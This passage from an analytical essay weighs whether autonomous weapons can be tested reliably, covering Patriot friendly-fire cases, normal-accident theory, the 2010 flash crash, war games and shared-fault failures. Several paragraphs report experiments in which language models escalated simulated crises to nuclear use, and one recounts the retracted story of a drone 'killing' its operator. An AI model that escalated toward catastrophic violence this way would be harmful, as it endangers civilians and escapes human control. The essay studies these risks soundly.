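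Neither version gives a date or mentions what happened to the other aircraft, so the story is more an illustration than evidence. The handbook gives a better-known example of the same kind, the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software treated a false signal from its landing legs as touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. The engineers had expected the false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. Leveson argues that a system may be unsafe even when every part works as specified, so testing the parts one by one will not reveal the danger. She and Thomas think such dangers can be found, and they promote a method of looking for unsafe interactions while a system is still being designed. They report that it has found causes of real accidents that older methods missed. They are judging their own method, but engineers clearly have other ways to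 look for dangers besides test flights.

### What driverless cars changed

In her early 2020 interview with The Irish Times, Nolan compared autonomous weapons with driverless cars. A car's task is fairly simple: "Go from A to B and don't get involved in a collision." She said that large, rich companies had worked on it for ten years or more, and nobody knew whether they would ever do it well enough for the public to allow such cars on the roads. A weapon's task is much harder because it has to find moving targets and weigh the harm to bystanders.

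Companies now run driverless taxis in several American cities, so Nolan was too pessimistic about self-driving cars. She had argued that engineers who could not manage the easier task of building these cars had no hope of making autonomous weapons reliable. That argument no longer holds, but success with cars does not show that engineers can make the weapons reliable either. The more important question is whether an armed force could copy the way the car companies succeeded.

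Driverless car companies relied partly on collecting an enormous number of representative trials. Road accidents in the United States kill a little more than one person for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a driverless fleet would have to cover between 200 and 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A fleet of 3,000 taxis, each driving 200 miles a day, could do that in 500 days, on the same streets where it would continue to operate. Crashes that only damage cars are far more common than deaths, so the company would learn a good deal from them within weeks. An armed force does not fight an enemy as part of its daily routine, so it cannot collect a comparable number of trials of its weapons.

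Taxi companies can also choose and map the streets they serve, and a car that cannot interpret its surroundings can usually stop, which may block traffic but will seldom kill anyone. Nolan's critics could fairly reply that a weapon can hold its fire. A drone that hunts vehicles may then only miss a target, but if a battery under missile attack does not fire, the people it protects may die, as happened at Dhahran. In either case, the software has to detect that its identification of a target is uncertain, but the Patriot crew's display showed the Tornado as a missile coming directly at them.

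In 2017 Hawley doubted that a "driver" who had been doing something else could suddenly take over from a car in trouble, and he described a dangerous middle ground between manual control and reliable automation. The taxi companies avoided this problem by removing the driver and restricting where the cars could go. For weapons, Nolan proposes the opposite, which is to keep people busy with the targeting. Both approaches avoid relying on a bored supervisor, but only Nolan's suits a place that nobody can map or restrict in advance.

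### Weapons in the field now

The best evidence would be the record of autonomous weapons. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026), the ICRC says these weapons are already in use and spreading fast. Some drones in Ukraine steer themselves through the last stretch of an attack but would not count as autonomous weapons under the UN experts' definition, because a pilot has already chosen the target. The ICRC rejects the claim that new weapons will be more humane and precise, citing the widespread devastation in today's most technologically advanced wars. But its paper is advocacy. It gives no figures for wrongful attacks by autonomous weapons and does not separate the damage they did from the damage done by bombs and shells that people aimed.

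An outsider would need to know how many attacks a weapon had made and how many were wrong to calculate its error rate, and preferably also how many people and vehicles it had correctly left alone. Armed forces seldom have much reason to publish these figures. Even for the Patriot in 2003, the Defense Science Board published only a summary because its full report is classified. The board admitted that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

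Human performance is no better documented. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The U.S. Navy attributed the mistake to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship and poor cohesion in the strike group. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December 2026. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. These cases confirm what members of the Lords committee told Nolan about human fallibility, but they cannot show whether people do better or worse than machines without a count of how often crews correctly held their fire.

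Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether an automated system or a person made the error. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports a general belief that a Patriot was responsible, but also that anonymous sources had blamed the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Until investigators settle that, the case cannot be counted as either kind of error.

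Failures in tests need different treatment from failures in war. In June 2023 newspapers around the world reported that a simulated US Air Force drone had "killed" its operator for interfering with its mission. The simulation had never taken place, and the officer who described it said he had meant a thought experiment. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argues that even a real result of this kind would have been no reason to abandon the drone, because tests are meant to find dangerous behaviour. He warns that developers will learn to hide failures if critics treat every reported one as a scandal. His example is six F-22 fighters whose navigation, fuel and some communications systems failed in 2007 as they crossed the International Date Line. The aircraft got home and engineers soon fixed the fault. Wood suggests that a manufacturer afraid of bad publicity might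 instead have kept the aircraft away from the date line until they had to cross it in a war.

Wood is right that a failed test is a poor argument against a weapon still in development, but his defence of testing assumes that somebody will act on the results, and nobody did with the Patriot. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that earlier exercises in the region had shown that too few aircraft could be positively identified. The Defense Science Board had seen the same weakness in many training exercises and was "puzzled" that it had never been properly fixed. In a 1992 working paper, Hawley had described the dangers of relying on the automatic mode, but the Army then reduced crew training and assigned less experienced people to the crews. Nolan's argument is mainly about faults that no test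 will find, but the Army knew about the Patriot's worst weaknesses before the invasion and used it without fixing them.

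## Whether interacting weapons could cause a war or a massacre by accident

### Two swarms and no joint test

The crews of the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 could stop firing after each mistake, and the pilots were not trying to outwit them. Autonomous weapons on opposing sides would react to each other, perhaps within seconds. This could produce interaction effects, which arise only when several systems or people act on one another, so testing one machine alone cannot reveal them.

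Nolan told the Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that when several actors interact in a system that has state, the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially. If one weapon can be in any of 100 relevant conditions, two can be in 10,000 combinations and five in 10 billion, before counting the order in which they act. A simulator could sample these combinations, but its developers would not have the enemy's software. Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that rivals are unlikely to share their algorithms, because an enemy who can predict a weapon's behaviour can manipulate it.

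In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, ICRAC (2024) describes two swarms of autonomous weapons that move close to each other in international airspace. Either side might lose its swarm if it waits a few seconds, so both have a strong incentive to program an immediate counterattack. A sensor error could then start a battle between two control programs that nobody had been able to test together. Nolan posted the submission on ICRAC's website, but it states the organisation's views.

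Suppose a swarm returns fire whenever it detects an attack, and in one encounter out of 1,000 it detects a nonexistent attack. Tested alone, it would fire one mistaken salvo per 1,000 encounters, and nobody would shoot back. If two such swarms faced each other, they would start a battle about once in 500 encounters. After the first salvo, the battle would continue without further errors, because each swarm would be responding to a real attack.

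ICRAC calls the outcome of such encounters "intrinsically unpredictable" but also says fast escalation is "possible and likely", and it can hardly be sure of both. The incentive to shoot quickly is a reason to expect escalation, but the result depends on the rules each side chooses. An armed force could test its swarm against many invented opponents, or program it to retreat instead of returning fire. But it could not measure how often the swarm would fail against the real opponent, whose program is secret.

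### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such failures in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect. A tightly coupled system has so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare.

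His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure valve stuck open and its indicator failed too. All this happened within 13 seconds, but the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck valve.

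Other researchers think good organisation can prevent such accidents. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, compares Perrow's view with this "high reliability theory". Its supporters point to aircraft-carrier crews and air traffic controllers, who do dangerous work with few accidents, and they recommend constant training and backup systems. Perrow's side replies that backups add new interactions, much as the standby order after the first Patriot shooting may have contributed to the second. UNIDIR also doubts that a careful crew can do much to prevent accidents with a weapon that operates largely out of the crew's sight.

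Perrow's theory, like Nolan's claim that accidents are "almost certain", gives no accident rate, so it is a weak basis for a forecast. It is more useful for design, since engineers can sometimes add slack.

Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think-tank, applied the theory to weapons. He assumed that an autonomous weapon could work lawfully in most conditions, which Nolan would dispute for many weapons, and asked how much damage it could do before someone corrected it. He compared radar-hunting weapons that might share the same faulty recognition software. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, but it destroys itself when it strikes, so it can hit only one wrong target. A reusable autonomous drone, which was hypothetical when Scharre wrote,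 might fly for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

Such a drone could also start a war. Nobody can recover a Harpy, so launching one is a decision to attack. But a government might send a reusable drone on patrol during a crisis, before it had decided to fight, and whether hostilities began would then depend on the drone's software.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The market crashes that Nolan mentioned to The Irish Times are the best-known real case of rival programs interacting badly. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 10% within minutes. According to Scharre, the official report traced the crash to a program that took 20 minutes to make a very large sale that would normally have taken hours. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale, and prices plunged.

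This explanation is disputed. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with using his own programs to manipulate the market, and a senior regulator held him "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the fall worse. Autonomous weapons might likewise interact badly by chance or because an enemy had learned to provoke them.

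The crash is evidence that competing programs can produce a result that few of their owners wanted, but it does not indicate how often weapons would do so. Trading programs respond to the same prices, so one large sale affects them all at once, whereas weapons affect each other only when they are close enough to detect each other. Trading programs also interact throughout every working day, while opposing swarms might meet a few times a year.

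### War games

In *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), published by RAND, an American research organisation, Yuna Wong describes a war game she designed there with colleagues. In the game, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance China, the dominant power in East Asia, and all sides had autonomous forces. Wong said the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". RAND lists inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous systems among the game's main findings.

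An account of the moves published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think-tank, suggests that misunderstanding mattered more than speed. China's AI ordered a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. When the blockade failed, China escalated to submarine warfare, an uncrewed cargo ship was sunk, and Chinese forces shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. The United States and Japan then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths, and China fired missiles at their fleets. People made most of the decisions on the American and Japanese side, so the first deaths probably resulted from a human choice. Earlier, when the allies had set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, China had only watched. This was one game about forces that did not yet exist, so it can show how a war might start but not how likely that is.

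Since 2024, researchers have also tested language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, in such games. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared them with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers changed with details of the scenario.

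Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another or against copies of themselves. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, both times because an accident had replaced its less extreme choice. No model ever made even a minor concession. The games illustrate how an accident can turn a severe crisis into a catastrophe, but Payne set the accident rate himself, and his accidents could only escalate the crisis.

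The results also depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.2 took part in three of the 2026 experiments. In Payne's tournament, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games against other models and itself. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told it to win against an opponent that could not retaliate, and it launched in at least 93% of runs in every scenario and language. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models multiple-choice questions, and none chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers about escalation. The language of the question can matter too. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when already winning, launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

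The experiments support Nolan's concern about conditions of use, but their percentages don't estimate how often weapons would fail, because a language model that advises a president is very different from the software that guides a drone. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time without a deadline, but every time with one. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Repeating a test also matters, because when Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions about escalation.

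People also escalate by mistake. Payne cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described how leaders before the First World War underestimated their opponents' resolve. The usual example of a person preventing escalation is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five, and reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Petrov's instructions required him to report an attack. Software would have followed those instructions, but another officer might have done so too.

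### Could enemies call a halt?

After the 2010 crash, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which automatically stop trading when prices fall too fast. They limit the damage but don't prevent the interactions that cause it, and more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. Circuit breakers work because an exchange can suspend trading for everyone at once, whereas war, as Scharre observes, has no arbiter who can call a "time out".

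Each side could still limit its own weapons, for example by programming a swarm to stop after ten shots until a person had reviewed them. This requires no trust, but an enemy who discovered the rule could provoke ten shots and then attack. A joint halt would avoid that problem, but each side would have to believe the other. In 1983 the Soviets could have used the hotline to ask whether the United States had launched missiles. Scharre points out that the answer would have been worthless, because the United States would have said no even if it had launched them.

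A halt is much more practical before a war than during one. In a crisis both governments may want to avoid fighting, and either can accept losing a few drones while people find out what happened. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND considered escalation less likely when people make the decisions and the losses are machines, because a destroyed machine gives less reason to retaliate than a dead crew. Rival governments could agree that their swarms will keep a minimum distance apart and withdraw if fired on. Each could check compliance by watching the other's swarm, without seeing its software.

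Losing an uncrewed machine matters less than losing people, which also makes it easier to decide to shoot. In RAND's game, attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft led to the sinking of the submarine, and Wong said it was "a different game" once people had died. Once a war is under way, a side that paused for a few seconds might lose its whole swarm, so neither side would be likely to accept a pause. CNAS (2021) warns that if combat becomes too fast for people to follow, they may lose control of escalation and find it harder to end a war.

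### A thousand weapons with the same fault

An accident could also kill many people without starting a war. Scharre notes that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every identical weapon, so a whole fleet might fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The F-22 failures at the International Date Line are an example.

Two hypothetical fleets each have 1,000 autonomous weapons. In the first, each weapon has an independent 1% chance of making one wrongful attack on any given day. In the second, all the weapons share a fault that some condition triggers on one day in 100, and every weapon then makes one wrongful attack that day.

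| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful attacks per day | 10 | 10 |
| Most days | 4 to 16 | 0 |
| A very bad day | Just over 20 | 1,000 |
| Chance of 30 days without a wrongful attack | Practically zero | 74% |

If each wrongful attack killed three people, both fleets would kill 30 a day on average, but the second fleet would kill 3,000 in one day. It would probably also look safer at first. After a clean month, its owners could point to 30,000 weapon-days without a wrongful attack. The 3/n rule would seem to put the error rate below one in 10,000, when it is really one in 100. The rule assumes independent trials, and the owners have had only 30, one for each day.

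Most real fleets would fall between these extremes. A fault that appears only in fog would affect just the weapons in fog, while one introduced by a bad software update or triggered by a particular date could affect them all. An enemy who could hack one weapon might be able to make the whole fleet attack its owners or civilians.

Scharre argues that people are safer in this respect because thousands of soldiers would rarely make exactly the same mistake at once. That is broadly right, although training can make people's errors more alike, as it did with the Patriot crews.

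Armed forces can limit the worst case even if they cannot measure its probability. The number of wrongful attacks cannot exceed the number of weapons in operation times the number of shots each carries. A force could field fewer weapons at a time, install updates on a few before the rest, and make permission to attack expire after an hour unless a person renews it. Running different software on different weapons would help less than it seems, because the versions that Knight and Leveson tested often failed together. An accidental massacre on the scale of the example would require many armed weapons among civilians, a fault shared by all the weapons, and nobody able to stop them in time.

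### Massacre on purpose

A ruler who wants to kill civilians presents a different problem, because more reliable weapons would make the killing easier. A ruler who needs thousands of soldiers has to worry that some will refuse to fire on a crowd, as soldiers sometimes do, but an autonomous weapon that worked perfectly would carry out the order. ICRAC warns that autonomous weapons could spread to armed groups, organised crime and the police, and it wants a treaty to cover police and border forces as well as armies.

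Better testing would make an accidental massacre less likely, but it would not prevent a deliberate one and might even help the ruler who ordered it. Limits on how many weapons anyone may have, and on whether they may target people at all, would help against both. There is therefore a reason to adopt Nolan's proposed restriction on targeting people even if her argument about testing is wrong, although a ruler willing to massacre civilians might well ignore a treaty.
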